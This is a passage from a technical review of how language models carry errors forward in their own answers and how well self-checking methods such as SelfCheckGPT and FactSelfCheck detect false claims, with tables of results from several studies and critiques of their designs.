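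A wrong answer to any of these questions can only be supported by a false claim. When GPT-4 wrongly answered that 9,677 was not prime, for example, it gave the factorisation 13 × 745, which equals 9,685. When the researchers asked in a new session whether 13 was a factor of 9,677, it answered no.

Both models opened with yes or no more than 95% of the time, before giving their reasons. A model does a limited amount of computation for each token, and theoretical results suggest this is too little to test a large number for primality or trace a long route in a single step. The opening word is then partly a guess. It stays in the context, and the explanation that follows has to fit it. Zhang and colleagues call this snowballing, because one error leads to others that the model would not otherwise make.

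To measure it, they extracted the supporting claim from each wrong answer and asked the same model about that claim in a new session.

| | ChatGPT, wrong answers | ChatGPT, claims rejected later | GPT-4, wrong answers | GPT-4, claims rejected later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flights | 410 | 396 (97%) | 442 | 417 (94%) |
| Primes | 339 | 125 (37%) | 374 | 346 (93%) |
| Senators | 153 | 98 (64%) | 435 | 323 (74%) |

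The usual summary is that ChatGPT recognised 67% of its own false claims and GPT-4 recognised 87%. Each figure is the average of three percentages that vary widely. (The paper prints 68.6% beside 98 of 153, which is 64.1%, so one of those numbers is wrong, but this changes ChatGPT's average by less than two points.) The senator results, 64% for ChatGPT and 74% for GPT-4, are more relevant to factual drafts because only the senator questions depend on remembering facts about the world.

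The commitment explanation fits these results, but so does the explanation that narrow questions are easier. Testing whether 9,677 is prime by trial division can take 25 divisions, while testing whether 13 divides it takes one. The senator questions differ in the same way, since one covers every senator a state has ever had and the other covers only John P. Hale. Separating the two explanations would require asking the narrow question both with and without the wrong answer in the context, but Zhang and colleagues asked it only in new sessions.

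The design could also have overstated the models' ability to recognise errors, because every claim the researchers re-checked was false and a model that tended to answer no would have scored well. It could also have understated that ability, because the yes/no questions repeated the false claim. The same kind of wording led ChatGPT to accept a wrong birth date for Fumio Kishida. GPT-4 made a similar mistake when it agreed that Willis Smith, a senator from North Carolina, had attended Dartmouth College. An open question about where he studied might have caught the error.

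Some separate evidence suggests that the order of answer and reasoning matters. When the researchers added "Let's think step by step" to the original questions, both models answered every senator question correctly, and GPT-4's errors on the primes fell from 374 to 37. The added prompt removes the early yes or no, as the commitment explanation requires, but it also gives the model more steps to work out the answer. GPT-4 still made 58 errors across the three sets, and in a new session it rejected the supporting claims in 55 of them, so an error in the middle of a chain of reasoning can apparently snowball too.

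### Snowballing in larger models

Those experiments used short questions that almost forced the model to commit to an answer early. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026) looked for snowballing in ordinary long answers from 11 open models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. It checked each claim in an answer and estimated how the share of false claims changed from start to end.

The table gives his estimates for three Qwen3 models on LongFact++, a set of prompts for long factual answers. The last column is the starting rate multiplied by the relative rise.

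| Model | False claims at the start | Relative rise by the end | False claims at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 63% | 14% | 72% |
| Qwen3-8B | 21% | 97% | 42% |
| Qwen3-32B | 11% | 153% | 28% |

Larger models make fewer false claims at both the start and the end of their answers, so it is strange that Chakrabarti concludes they are less reliable. The pattern is also partly arithmetic. On biographies, 97% of the smallest model's claims were false at the start, so its rate could hardly rise. But the larger models' decline is also larger in absolute terms, since the 32-billion-parameter model lost about 17 points over an answer and the smallest about 9.

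He also measured how often one false claim followed another in Qwen3 models from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. From the smallest model to the largest, the chance of a false claim after a true one fell from 74% to 29%. A claim was 1.08 times as likely to be false after a false claim as after a true one in the smallest model and 1.71 times as likely in the largest, so the chance of a false claim after a false one fell from about 80% to about 50%. Errors therefore become rarer as models grow, but each one becomes a stronger sign that the next claim is false.

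Early errors don't necessarily cause later ones. A model may begin with the facts it knows best and move on to obscure ones, which would make late claims worse even if early errors had no influence. False claims may also cluster because a paragraph covers a part of someone's life that the model knows little about. The effect remained when the analysis was restricted to answers that contained both true and false claims, which rules out the explanation that some topics are harder throughout. Differences within a topic could still explain it.

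Chakrabarti also intervened while the models were writing. Where a model disagreed sharply with a stronger one, he adjusted the weaker model's next-token probabilities to reduce the spread of the disagreement without changing its average. False claims in the rest of the answer fell by 35–74%. When he intervened only between one false claim and the next, he prevented 21–60% of the second false claims. This is better evidence that something in the continuation carries errors forward, but the adjustment uses the stronger model's probabilities, so it may also have introduced some of that model's knowledge.

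If early errors do cause later ones, isolated checks should help most near the end of a long answer, where more possible errors come before each claim. A question about a birthplace or a date, asked in isolation, would not have the earlier text and its possible mistakes in its context.

### Wrong drafts pull new answers towards them

Giving a model somebody else's mistakes is one way to distinguish copying from commitment, because only commitment requires the model to have made the claim itself. Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) did this in *Contextual Drag* with 11 reasoning models and eight sets of problems in mathematics, science, general knowledge, code and number puzzles.

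The drafts were wrong solutions written by the three open models that had done best on each problem set. Those models had given at least two right and two wrong answers to every problem used, so the problems were hard but solvable and the wrong solutions were reasonably convincing. Each tested model attempted the problems with no draft, with one wrong draft and with two. The prompt instructed it to check each draft step by step, give a verdict and then write a correct solution.

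| Accuracy in per cent | No draft | One wrong draft | Two wrong drafts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, competition mathematics (HMMT 2025) | 91.1 | 84.8 | 85.7 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, same problems | 61.0 | 48.5 | 49.1 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, graduate science (GPQA) | 58.2 | 35.7 | 31.9 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, exam questions (MMLU-Redux) | 67.6 | 42.3 | 31.6 |
| Qwen3-32B, exam questions (MMLU-Redux) | 70.6 | 40.5 | 22.0 |

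Drops of 10 to 20 points were typical, and many were larger. With two wrong drafts, Qwen3-32B scored below the 25% expected from guessing among four options, so the drafts must have pulled it towards particular wrong answers. The strongest closed models lost at most 7.5 points, and sometimes nothing. But because of cost, these models were tested only on mathematics, with just 10 to 21 problems in each set, so a difference of a few points is weak evidence.

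GPT-OSS-20B had some of the largest losses. Its score on the exam questions, for example, fell from 58.9% to 22.7% with one wrong draft. It had written none of the drafts it saw, so the losses are hard to explain by commitment or by leniency towards its own text. This is the clearest evidence that a wrong answer in the context can do harm without either.

A wrong draft influences the structure of a new solution as well as its final answer. In the Game of 24, a player combines four numbers with arithmetic operations to make 24, and each attempt can be drawn as a tree of operations. Cheng and colleagues counted the changes needed to turn one tree into another. After seeing a wrong draft, models wrote solutions that were closer to it than those they wrote from scratch.

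#### Telling the model that the draft is wrong

Cheng and colleagues tried warning the model in the prompt that the draft was incorrect and that it should not copy the draft's answer. Accuracy still fell well below the level without a draft on every kind of problem they report except MMLU-Redux, which relies more on knowledge than on long reasoning.

Judging the draft wrong before solving the problem helped some models more than others. When they had correctly rejected the draft, the Nemotron models largely recovered, but GPT-OSS-20B did not. On one mathematics set, it scored 33.9% after rejecting the draft, compared with 58.6% when it had not seen one. The two figures cover somewhat different cases because the first includes only correct verdicts, but that selection should have favoured the model.

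They then trained GPT-OSS-20B to start again from scratch whenever it rejected a draft. On another mathematics set, this raised its accuracy when it was shown one wrong draft from 17.5% to 40.6%, still below the 51.9% it reached without a draft. The training also made it worse at using correct drafts. Hiding every draft similarly loses the benefit of correct ones, which generally improved the models' answers.

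#### What this means for facts

Most of these problems take several steps to solve, so a wrong draft gives the model faulty reasoning to follow, whereas a wrong birthplace is just a wrong answer. The exam questions are the most like factual recall, and on those the drafts did great damage only when the model was given no warning.

This exception offers limited reassurance, because a warning that the draft is wrong also makes a multiple-choice question easier by ruling out one of the options. More importantly, nobody can give that warning during a self-check, when the model is still trying to establish whether the claim is wrong.

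Simhi and colleagues provide evidence from short factual questions. They took questions that a small model had answered correctly in all six attempts, then placed three unrelated questions with false answers before each one. A typical false answer gave helium as the element with the symbol H. The three models they tested then got 11–24% of the questions wrong. The error rates were only 4–12% with an instruction to be factual and one worked example.

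None of the false answers answered the new question, so the model had nothing to copy. It may instead have continued a pattern of plausible but wrong answers. A draft with several false claims could have the same effect when the model checks the draft's other claims, including ones it could otherwise judge correctly.

### The same error in the model's answer and in the user's message

A test of leniency has to keep the error the same and change only whose text it appears to be, as *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) does. In one condition, the user asks for 1 + 1, and Tsui inserts "The answer is 3" as the beginning of the model's reply and lets the model continue. In the other, the user's message contains both the question and the wrong answer, and the model writes a new reply.

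The benchmark has 286 trivial tasks of this kind, 1,313 school mathematics problems with a planted error, and 448 harder mathematics problems with errors that a language model had made. Tsui ran them on 14 open models that were not reasoning models and measured how often each reached the right final answer. The blind spot is the share of its success with user errors that a model loses when the error is in its own reply:

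blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's reply / accuracy with the error in the user's message)

A value of 0 means that the location of the error makes no difference, and 1 means that the model never recovers from errors in its own reply. Tsui also tested Claude Sonnet 4, which reached the right answer on 99.7% of the trivial tasks when the user made the error and 42.7% when the error was in its own reply. Its blind spot on these tasks was therefore 1 − 42.7/99.7, or about 57%. The 14 open models averaged 64.5% over all three sets.

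The question and the error are the same in both cases, so neither missing knowledge nor an easier question can explain the difference. Simple copying can't explain it either, because the wrong text is in the context both times. But the position of the text shows whose words they are and also determines whether the model is continuing an answer or starting one, and Tsui acknowledges that the design can't vary these separately. A model halfway through a reply may continue smoothly whether or not it would judge the last sentence correct, which is much the same as commitment.

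The result with "Wait" suggests that models fail to correct their own errors in large part because nothing prompts them to reconsider. When Tsui added that one word after the error in the model's reply, the blind spot shrank by 89.3% on average. The error was in the same place and still looked like the model's own text, but the model now had to continue from a word that often comes before a correction. "But" and "However" helped too, though less. Every item contained an error, so these scores don't measure how often adding these words would make a model abandon a correct answer.

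Tsui traces the blind spot to training examples. In five ordinary collections of example conversations, the typical answer contained no words that mark a correction, such as "wait" or "hold on". In two collections written by reasoning models, it contained 30 in one and 170 in the other. Training Llama 3.1 8B on 5,306 examples from one of those two collections cut its blind spot by 76%. Reasoning models showed little or no blind spot, and a few were slightly better at correcting errors in their own replies.

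The models' internal activations (the numbers a network computes as it processes text) also provide some evidence. Tsui compared them in two small models under the two conditions and found a consistent difference. When he shifted the activations towards the values they take when the error is the user's, the models corrected more errors in their own replies. "Wait" barely shifted the activations this way, so it probably works through a different mechanism.

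The 64.5% figure doesn't measure how often models miss their own errors when asked to review an answer, because the experiment never asks for a review. It also provides little evidence about natural factual errors. Tsui tested those separately by taking factual errors that two small models had actually made and showing them to the same models in a user's message. Qwen2.5 7B corrected 5.3% of 76 errors and Llama 3.1 8B corrected 10.8% of 130. Changing the apparent author of a false claim may therefore help little when the model can still see the claim.

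### Reviewing in a new session

People often apply this idea by pasting a model's work into a new conversation and asking for a review. *Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) tested whether that works better than asking in the original conversation. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 artifacts in Korean (ten pieces of code, ten technical documents and ten presentation scripts), planted five errors in each, and reviewed them three times under each of four conditions. A program then matched the review findings to the 150 planted errors.

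| Review | What the reviewer saw | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New session | Artifact only | 31.5 | 27.1 | 28.6 |
| Self-review | Artifact and full conversation | 26.2 | 28.3 | 27.1 |
| New session with the request | Artifact and the original request | 27.4 | 21.8 | 23.8 |
| Second self-review | Artifact, full conversation and the first review | 21.0 | 22.7 | 21.7 |

The new session significantly beat the second self-review (p = 0.004 after correcting for three comparisons). It did not significantly beat the single self-review (p = 0.26) or the new session with the original request (p = 0.057). Counting only factual errors, the new session found 48% and the single self-review found 50%.

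The first version of the paper claimed an advantage over all three alternatives. Song withdrew part of that claim after checking his records. In one of the three self-review runs, 92% of the error descriptions also appeared word for word in the script that wrote the results files. He could no longer confirm that they were unedited findings from a review, so he excluded the run.

That run had the lowest self-review score, with an F1 of 19.4 against 25.7 and 28.6 in the others. Including it would make the new session's advantage over self-review statistically significant (p = 0.043), but a result that depends on one doubtful run is weak evidence. The other runs have no raw output on record either, which Song says leaves them unverified.

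The scores also varied a lot between runs. The new session scored 37.2 in the first run, 25.0 in the second and 23.7 in the third. It ranked first only in the first run, and in the second it scored lower than the single self-review.

Language complicates even the comparison with the second self-review, because reviews in the original conversation were in Korean and those in new sessions were in English. Claude may review better in English, but the matching program compared keywords with descriptions in Korean and could have given the English reviews too little credit, so the direction of the bias is unknown.

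A reviewer in a new session does not see the conversation but still reads the artifact. One presentation script credited OpenAI with creating the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting language models to other software, when Anthropic created it. The reviewer in the new session read this false statement before judging it. In an isolated check, the model would see only the question of which company created the protocol. Song's experiment therefore tests whether hiding the conversation helps, and the pull towards a wrong draft that Cheng and colleagues measured would remain in every condition.

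The small difference between a new session and a single self-review also fits Tsui's finding that reasoning models have little blind spot. But the experiment isn't a strong test of commitment, because the errors were planted after Claude had written the artifacts. Claude had not built the rest of its work on them, the way GPT-4 built an explanation on a mistaken yes or no.

### Which errors isolation can recover

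Removing the draft helps most when the model has the fact but the draft kept the model from using it. To test whether a model has a fact, Simhi and colleagues had it answer a question six times, once with greedy decoding and five times at a temperature of 0.5. They treated the fact as known if all six answers were right and as missing if none were. They left out questions with mixed results, where the cause of an error is harder to determine.

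If the model knows a fact but got it wrong in the draft, an isolated question can produce the right answer and let the model correct the draft. If the model doesn't know the fact, the question can at best expose a guess by producing a different answer, and the false claim passes if the model makes the same guess again. The model recalls some facts inconsistently, so an isolated question about one of them may or may not produce the right answer.

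The share of errors that isolation can catch is uncertain. ChatGPT and GPT-4 rejected 64% and 74% of their false claims about senators when Zhang and colleagues asked a direct question about one claim in a new session. The two small models in Tsui's test corrected only 5% and 11% of their factual errors when shown their whole wrong answer under another name. We would expect this gap if narrow questions and a clean context help more than a change of apparent author. But the comparison is far too loose to prove that, because the tests used different models and Zhang and colleagues designed their questions so that a wrong answer would contain a claim that was easy to check.

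An isolated prompt can itself cause errors. After an instruction to be factual, models got 4–12% of known facts wrong, even though nothing in that prompt was false or misleading. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, had correctly named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal, then changed its answer to the Arctic fox. If a check made errors at that rate, it would contradict about one or two of every 20 true claims about facts the model knows. The models were small, and the rate for a current model may be much lower, but errors of this kind could explain why Chain-of-Verification deleted some correct names.

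### What would separate the explanations

Copying is the easiest explanation to separate from the others using the evidence. Wrong drafts lowered the accuracy of models that had not written them, even when those models were told to check the drafts. The joint variant's gains are weaker but fairly direct evidence that narrow questions help. Commitment and leniency are much harder to isolate. In Tsui's experiment, an error in the model's own reply is both text the model wrote and text it has already begun to continue. In the snowballing experiments, the effect of commitment is mixed with the difficulty of the original question.

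A better experiment would take a set of factual drafts and ask the same open verification questions about them under four conditions: with no draft, with the draft shown as the model's own earlier reply, with the same draft in a user's message, and with a different model's draft that contains the same false claim. If the model answered as accurately with the draft in a user's message as with no draft, the main problem would be that the draft appears to be the model's own. If all three drafts reduced accuracy equally, the main problem would be that the model copies from the draft. No published study seems to have done this with long factual drafts.

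The amount of computation needed for checking would depend on whether leniency or copying is the main cause of missed errors. If leniency were the main cause, a developer could present the draft as someone else's work and check all of its claims in one prompt. If copying is the main cause, as the results on wrong drafts suggest it may be for many open models, the model must not see a claim while it answers the question about it.

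## SelfCheckGPT: flagging sentences that change when the answer is generated again

Chain-of-Verification checks only the claims that its questions cover. Resampling needs no questions, because a program can compare every sentence of the draft with the new answers. The best-known version is *SelfCheckGPT* (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023), developed at the University of Cambridge.

SelfCheckGPT assumes that a model's answers will be consistent when they state facts it learned in training, and will vary when they don't. For example, a model will nearly always continue "Lionel Messi is a" with "footballer". But "John Smith is a" doesn't identify a particular person, so the profession would probably change if the model answered ten more times. A single answer wouldn't reveal this difference, because both sentences would sound equally confident.

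The assumption can fail in two ways. A model may have learned a fact but leave it out of most of its answers, so a true claim looks made up. It may also give the same wrong answer every time, in which case resampling doesn't expose the error.

### From a draft to a score for each sentence

The model writes the draft, at temperature 0 in the original experiments. It then answers the same query N more times at temperature 1. A comparison method checks each sentence of the draft against each of the N samples and averages the results into a score. In most versions, the score ranges from 0 (the samples support the sentence) to 1 (they don't).

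This is an isolated check because the model writes each sample without seeing the draft. The comparison does place a sentence from the draft beside a sample, but it only requires judging whether the sample supports the sentence, which in principle needs no knowledge of the subject.

Like factored verification, resampling removes the influence of the draft, but it doesn't make the task any easier. Each sample is a full-length answer, so an early mistake can still lead to later ones in the same sample. The samples also answer the original broad query instead of a narrow question, so a new list of New York politicians may well include Hillary Clinton again.

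### Five ways to compare a sentence with a sample

Manakul and colleagues tried five comparison methods, which range from counting words to asking another language model.

**BERTScore** measures how similar two sentences are by comparing numerical representations of their words. The program finds the sentence in each sample most similar to the draft's sentence, averages these similarities and subtracts the average from 1. Similarity is a rough measure of agreement, since two sentences that differ only in a birth year are very similar.

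**Question answering** turns the sentence into multiple-choice questions. A separate model answers each question twice, once from the draft and once from a sample, and the program counts matches and mismatches. With the settings in the paper, the score is

4^mismatches / (4^matches + 4^mismatches)

so three matches and one mismatch give 4/68, or about 0.06. A sample counts for less if it doesn't seem to contain an answer.

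**The n-gram method** counts how often words or short sequences of words occur in the samples and the draft. Its best version uses single words and scores a sentence by its rarest one. For example, a sentence claiming that someone attended Dartmouth gets a high score if no sample contains the word "Dartmouth". The score can exceed 1.

**The entailment method** uses a smaller model that researchers have trained to classify pairs of texts. Given a sample and a sentence, it produces one raw score for entailment (the sample implies the sentence), one for contradiction and one for neutral. SelfCheckGPT ignores the neutral score and calculates

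P(contradiction) = exp(z_c) / (exp(z_e) + exp(z_c))

where z_e and z_c are the raw scores for entailment and contradiction. If z_e = 1 and z_c = 2, the result is 0.73. The sentence's score is the average of this probability over the N samples.

**The prompt method** gives a language model one sample and one sentence and asks whether the sample supports the sentence, yes or no. A yes counts as 0, a no as 1 and anything else as 0.5. If x_n is the value for sample n, then

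score = (x_1 + x_2 + … + x_N) / N

Suppose a draft says that a novelist studied law in Leeds, and the verdicts from five samples are yes, yes, no, yes and unclear. The score is (0 + 0 + 1 + 0 + 0.5) / 5 = 0.30. This makes the sentence more suspect than one that scored 0.10, but it doesn't mean that the sentence has a 30% chance of being false. The user still has to choose a cut-off.

### The biography experiment

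To test the methods, Manakul and colleagues had GPT-3, an OpenAI model from before ChatGPT, write Wikipedia-style passages on 238 subjects, nearly all of them people. To avoid very obscure subjects, they chose from the longest fifth of the paragraphs in WikiBio, a dataset of opening paragraphs from Wikipedia. GPT-3 then wrote 20 more passages on each subject.

Human annotators labelled all 1,908 sentences in the drafts. They judged 27.0% accurate, 33.1% partly wrong and 39.9% wholly invented. Two people labelled 201 of the sentences. They agreed substantially on whether a sentence contained an error (a kappa of 0.75, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). When their labels differed, the sentence got the worse one.

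The first three columns below give the area under the precision-recall curve, multiplied by 100. The last gives the correlation between a passage's average score and its average human label.

| Method | Sentences with any error | Wholly invented sentences, harder subset | Accurate sentences | Passage correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 72.96 | 29.72 | 27.04 | none |
| GPT-3's average token improbability | 83.21 | 38.89 | 53.97 | 0.57 |
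| GPT-3's least probable token | 87.51 | 35.88 | 50.46 | 0.58 |
| SelfCheckGPT, BERTScore | 81.96 | 45.96 | 44.23 | 0.58 |
| SelfCheckGPT, question answering | 84.26 | 40.06 | 48.14 | 0.61 |
| SelfCheckGPT, rarest word | 85.63 | 41.04 | 58.47 | 0.65 |
| SelfCheckGPT, entailment | 92.50 | 45.17 | 66.08 | 0.74 |
| SelfCheckGPT, prompt | 93.42 | 53.19 | 67.09 | 0.78 |

Because 73% of the sentences contained an error, guessing scores 72.96 at finding them. The prompt method scores 93.42, the figure people usually quote, which is about three quarters of the way from guessing to a perfect score. At finding accurate sentences, it gets a little over half of the way.

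On the harder subset, the prompt method covers only a third of the distance between guessing and a perfect score. Manakul and colleagues made this subset by removing the 32 passages that GPT-3 had invented entirely, since a detector can do well on those just by recognising that the model lacks information about the person. The subset is therefore a better test of whether a detector can find the bad sentences within a passage. It has 1,632 sentences, of which 485 were wholly invented. The prompt method scored 53.19 on it, compared with 29.72 for guessing.

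The published counts show that the harder subset also groups partly wrong sentences with accurate ones. If a detector ranks a sentence with one wrong date above a wholly invented sentence, its score drops, although a user would want it to flag both. The 53.19 therefore probably understates how well the method finds errors in general.

Two of the five methods clearly beat GPT-3's own token probabilities. On the main task, the other three scored below the simplest alternative, which looks at the least probable token in each sentence (87.51). But resampling needs only the text of the answers, while many companies don't reveal token probabilities. Using another model's probabilities instead worked poorly. When Llama 30B's replaced GPT-3's, average token improbability scored only 75.43.

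The passage-level correlation of 0.78 makes the method useful for deciding which biographies to distrust as a whole. But a passage's average label doesn't show where the errors are, because it is 0.5 both when every sentence is partly wrong and when half the sentences are accurate and half are invented.

#### Samples compared with a real reference

Manakul and colleagues also ran the same comparisons with the opening paragraph of the subject's real Wikipedia article in place of the 20 samples. The prompt method gave the following results.

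| Text for comparison | Sentences with any error | Wholly invented sentences, harder subset | Accurate sentences | Passage correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 samples from GPT-3 | 93.42 | 53.19 | 67.09 | 0.78 |
| Wikipedia paragraph | 93.59 | 65.26 | 73.11 | 0.86 |

The samples did as well as the Wikipedia paragraph on the main task but 12 points worse on the harder subset. The main task has too many false sentences to show the difference. These results don't support the claim, sometimes based on the main task, that a model's own samples can replace a reference text. A fuller reference might have widened the gap, because a single paragraph leaves out many true facts about a person.

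#### Fewer samples and a different judge

More samples helped, but with diminishing returns. Using 4 samples instead of 20 lowered the prompt method's passage correlation only from 0.78 to 0.76. The n-gram method needed the most samples before its performance levelled off, as we would expect of a method that counts words.

In the main results, GPT-3 wrote the drafts and samples, but ChatGPT compared them. When GPT-3 also did the comparison, it scored 0.73 with 4 samples, compared with 0.76 when ChatGPT was the judge. The two judges agreed on about 82% of the sentence–sample pairs. GPT-3 could therefore check itself reasonably well, though the choice of judge mattered more than the number of samples. Weaker models failed at the comparison in early trials.

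### When a sample doesn't mention the claim

A sample that contradicts a claim is evidence against it, but one that omits the claim is much harder to interpret. The comparison methods differ greatly in how they treat omissions.

Suppose a draft says that a scientist went to school in Ghent, and a sample doesn't mention her schooling. An entailment model might give a 4% probability to entailment, 90% to neutral and 6% to contradiction (the numbers are invented). *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) describes three ways to turn such probabilities into a score. The table applies them to this sample and includes the prompt method for comparison.

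| Rule | Calculation | Suspicion from this sample |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt method | "Does the sample support the sentence?" No | 1.00 |
| Lack of entailment | 1 − 0.04 | 0.96 |
| Contradiction, ignoring neutral (as in SelfCheckGPT) | 0.06 / (0.04 + 0.06) | 0.60 |
| Contradiction alone | 0.06 | 0.06 |

When a sample doesn't mention a claim, the omission counts as near-certain evidence against the claim under one rule and as almost no evidence under another. SelfCheckGPT's entailment rule is the least predictable of the four because, after it discards the 90% neutral probability, the score depends on the ratio of the two small probabilities that remain. Here they are 6% and 4%, which gives 0.60, and swapping them would give 0.40.

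None of these rules is right for every query. If the query is where the scientist went to school, every sample should name a school, and one that doesn't probably means the model lacks the information. But an eight-sentence biography has to omit most of what the model has learned about the scientist, so rules that penalize omissions will flag true but minor details, such as a school, more often than the facts that every biography includes. A rule that counts only contradictions is too lenient. If the draft invents a regional chess prize, the invention will pass because the samples probably won't mention the prize at all.

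The question-answering version of SelfCheckGPT offers a little evidence that it matters how the method handles samples that lack the relevant information. When Manakul and colleagues gave less weight to samples that didn't seem to contain an answer, its passage correlation rose from 0.56 to 0.61, but the score for finding sentences with errors rose by only about one point.

### When a sentence mixes true and false claims

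Manakul and colleagues acknowledge that one sentence can contain both true and false information. For example, "She was born in Ghent in 1931, studied chemistry in Leuven and won the Francqui Prize" makes at least four claims. If only the prize is wrong, the user can't tell from a high sentence score which part to distrust, and deleting the sentence would also remove the true claims.

Sentences that state several facts can also look less reliable than they are. Suppose each true fact about a person appears in 80% of the samples, independently of the others. A sentence with one such fact is fully supported by 80% of the samples and gets a prompt score of about 0.20. A sentence with three is fully supported by only 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 51%, and gets a score of about 0.49, although all three facts are true. The actual effect should be smaller because real facts aren't independent. For example,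 a sample that covers someone's education is likely to mention both the subject and the university. But the effect still raises the scores of sentences with many facts, which are common in biographies.

A score for a whole answer has the same problem on a larger scale, because it can give a user reason to distrust a page without showing which line to check.

### FactSelfCheck: scoring one fact at a time

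*FactSelfCheck* (Sawczyn, Binkowski and colleagues, 2025) compares single facts instead of sentences. It represents each fact as a triple of two things and the relation between them, such as (Robert Smith, member of, The Cure). The average sentence in the GPT-3 biographies contained 3.2 such facts.

A language model (Llama 3.1 70B) first lists the people, places and other entities in the draft, then the relations between them, and finally the facts in each sentence. In the simplest variant, as in the prompt method, the model judges whether each sample supports each fact, and the answers are averaged. Two other variants also extract facts from the samples. One calculates the share of samples that lack exactly the same triple, and the other has the model judge whether the facts from a sample support the fact in question. To compare their method with SelfCheckGPT on sentences, Sawczyn and colleagues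 gave each sentence either the average score of its facts or the score of its most suspect fact. Using the most suspect fact usually worked better, which makes sense because one false fact makes a sentence false.

#### What the smaller unit gains

FactSelfCheck was no better than SelfCheckGPT at finding false sentences in the GPT-3 biographies. Its best variant scored 92.45, while SelfCheckGPT's prompt method, rerun with Llama 3.1 70B as the judge, scored 93.60.

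Sawczyn and colleagues also built a second dataset from 460 longer answers by ChatGPT and Llama 2 70B Chat, with 20 samples for each answer. Only 21.7% of its sentences contained errors. At finding those sentences, the variant that counts exact triples scored 48.52, slightly ahead of the prompt method's 46.91. But at finding accurate sentences it scored 80.21, barely above the 78.30 for guessing, while the prompt method scored 88.39. The same variant had been the weakest on the biographies, so a user could not have known in advance to choose it. Some of the answers came from a version of ChatGPT that was no longer available, so a later version generated their samples, and some disagreements may reflect the change of model.

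FactSelfCheck outperforms SelfCheckGPT when the task is to judge facts. GPT-4o labelled 5,488 facts from the biographies by checking each against the subject's Wikipedia biography. On these facts, FactSelfCheck scored 93.41, while SelfCheckGPT scored 86.18 when each fact received the average score of the sentences containing it. Guessing scored about 66.

The counts behind this result show where the difference lies.

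| | False facts flagged (of 3,705) | True facts wrongly flagged (of 1,783) |
|---|---|---|
| SelfCheckGPT, prompt | 3,503 (95%) | 1,213 (68%) |
| FactSelfCheck | 3,530 (95%) | 832 (47%) |

SelfCheckGPT and FactSelfCheck both caught nearly all the false facts. FactSelfCheck caught 27 more of them and correctly left 381 more true facts unflagged. We would expect this if the main problem with scoring whole sentences is that true facts get flagged along with false ones in the same sentence. In one biography of the Bosnian goalkeeper Kenan Hasagić, for example, SelfCheckGPT flagged every sentence, although some of the facts in them were right.

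The best cut-off for separating good from bad sentences also differed, at a score of 0.75 for SelfCheckGPT and 0.30 for FactSelfCheck. Both methods used the same judge and samples, so the difference suggests that many true sentences lack full support in most samples. Sawczyn and colleagues chose both cut-offs on the data they tested, so both sets of counts are somewhat better than they would be on new data.

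GPT-4o labeled each fact only by whether the person's Wikipedia biography supported it. A true detail that the biography omits may count as false, so some of the "false facts flagged" may be correct. The method also flagged almost half of the true facts, so even at this level it is far from safe as an automatic filter.

Sawczyn and colleagues then gave the flagged material to GPT-4o and asked it to correct the biographies from memory. Without any flags, 23% of the resulting sentences were factual. With a list of suspect sentences the share was 25%, and with a list of suspect facts it was 31%. Their headline figure, a 35.5% increase in factual content, is the relative increase from about 23% to 31%. Most sentences were still wrong, but flagging specific facts helped more than flagging whole sentences.

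Checking individual facts instead of whole sentences introduces new errors. The language model found no facts in 1% of the biography sentences and 6% of those in the second dataset, and those sentences received a default score of 0.5. It found 85 facts in one sentence, which looks like a malfunction. Checking facts also took about three times as many model calls per biography as checking sentences.

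More recently, Bouchard and colleagues compared scoring whole sentences with scoring individual claims across several models and datasets, including 400 new questions on science and geography. Scoring claims generally worked better. The simplest method, which averages how strongly each sample entails the claim, did at least as well as more complex ones, such as pairing each claim with its closest match in every sample or building a network of claims and answers. Splitting the draft into claims may therefore bring most of the benefit, without splitting the samples too.

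### Comparisons on newer models

GPT-3 is long out of date, so the ranking of detectors needs testing on newer models. *HalluScan* (Cherif, 2026) compares six detectors on four open models. It reports the highest AUROC, 0.688, for self-evaluation, in which a model rates its confidence in its own claims, and the second highest, 0.638, for self-consistency across five samples. The study's design is too weak to support this ranking, which would otherwise count against resampling.

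The models are very small, with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters, and they answered only 50 questions from each of three sets. They got 93% of the answers wrong on TruthfulQA, which is built around common misconceptions, and 2.5% wrong on a set of school science questions. When the sets are pooled, a detector can do well just by giving one set higher scores than another. When Cherif instead averaged the results for each combination of model and question set, the order reversed, with 0.686 for self-consistency and 0.627 for self-evaluation, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. Self-consistency's best result for a question set, 0.932 on the science questions, is based on five wrong answers.

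Three of the six detectors tended to rate correct answers as more suspect than wrong ones, and Cherif reversed their scores after seeing this. Reversing a detector's scores changes its AUROC to 1 minus the original value. One of these detectors, which looks up evidence, has a pooled AUROC of 0.454 after the reversal, so its AUROC must have been 0.546 before, and the reversal made it worse.

The self-consistency detector also differs from SelfCheckGPT. It measures how much the five samples agree with one another and never compares them with a particular sentence of a draft. The paper also describes self-evaluation inconsistently, first as a rating of each claim and later as a measure of similarity between responses, so it isn't clear what came first. On Natural Questions, the set closest to plain factual recall, self-consistency scored 0.64 and self-evaluation 0.56, but with 200 answers this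 is only weak evidence that self-consistency works better.

*OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) provides a more reliable comparison of 16 detectors on 17 datasets. It used the same drafts for every detector and the same five samples for every detector that needed them. The main results cover two Llama 3 models and two Qwen3 models, with 3 to 14 billion parameters. The table gives the average AUROC on question answering for six of the detectors.

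| Detector | Llama 3.2 3B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B | Qwen3 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence that the model states in words | 0.63 | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.64 |
| SelfCheckGPT, BERTScore | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.60 |
| SelfCheckGPT, entailment | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| Perplexity (how improbable the answer's tokens are) | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
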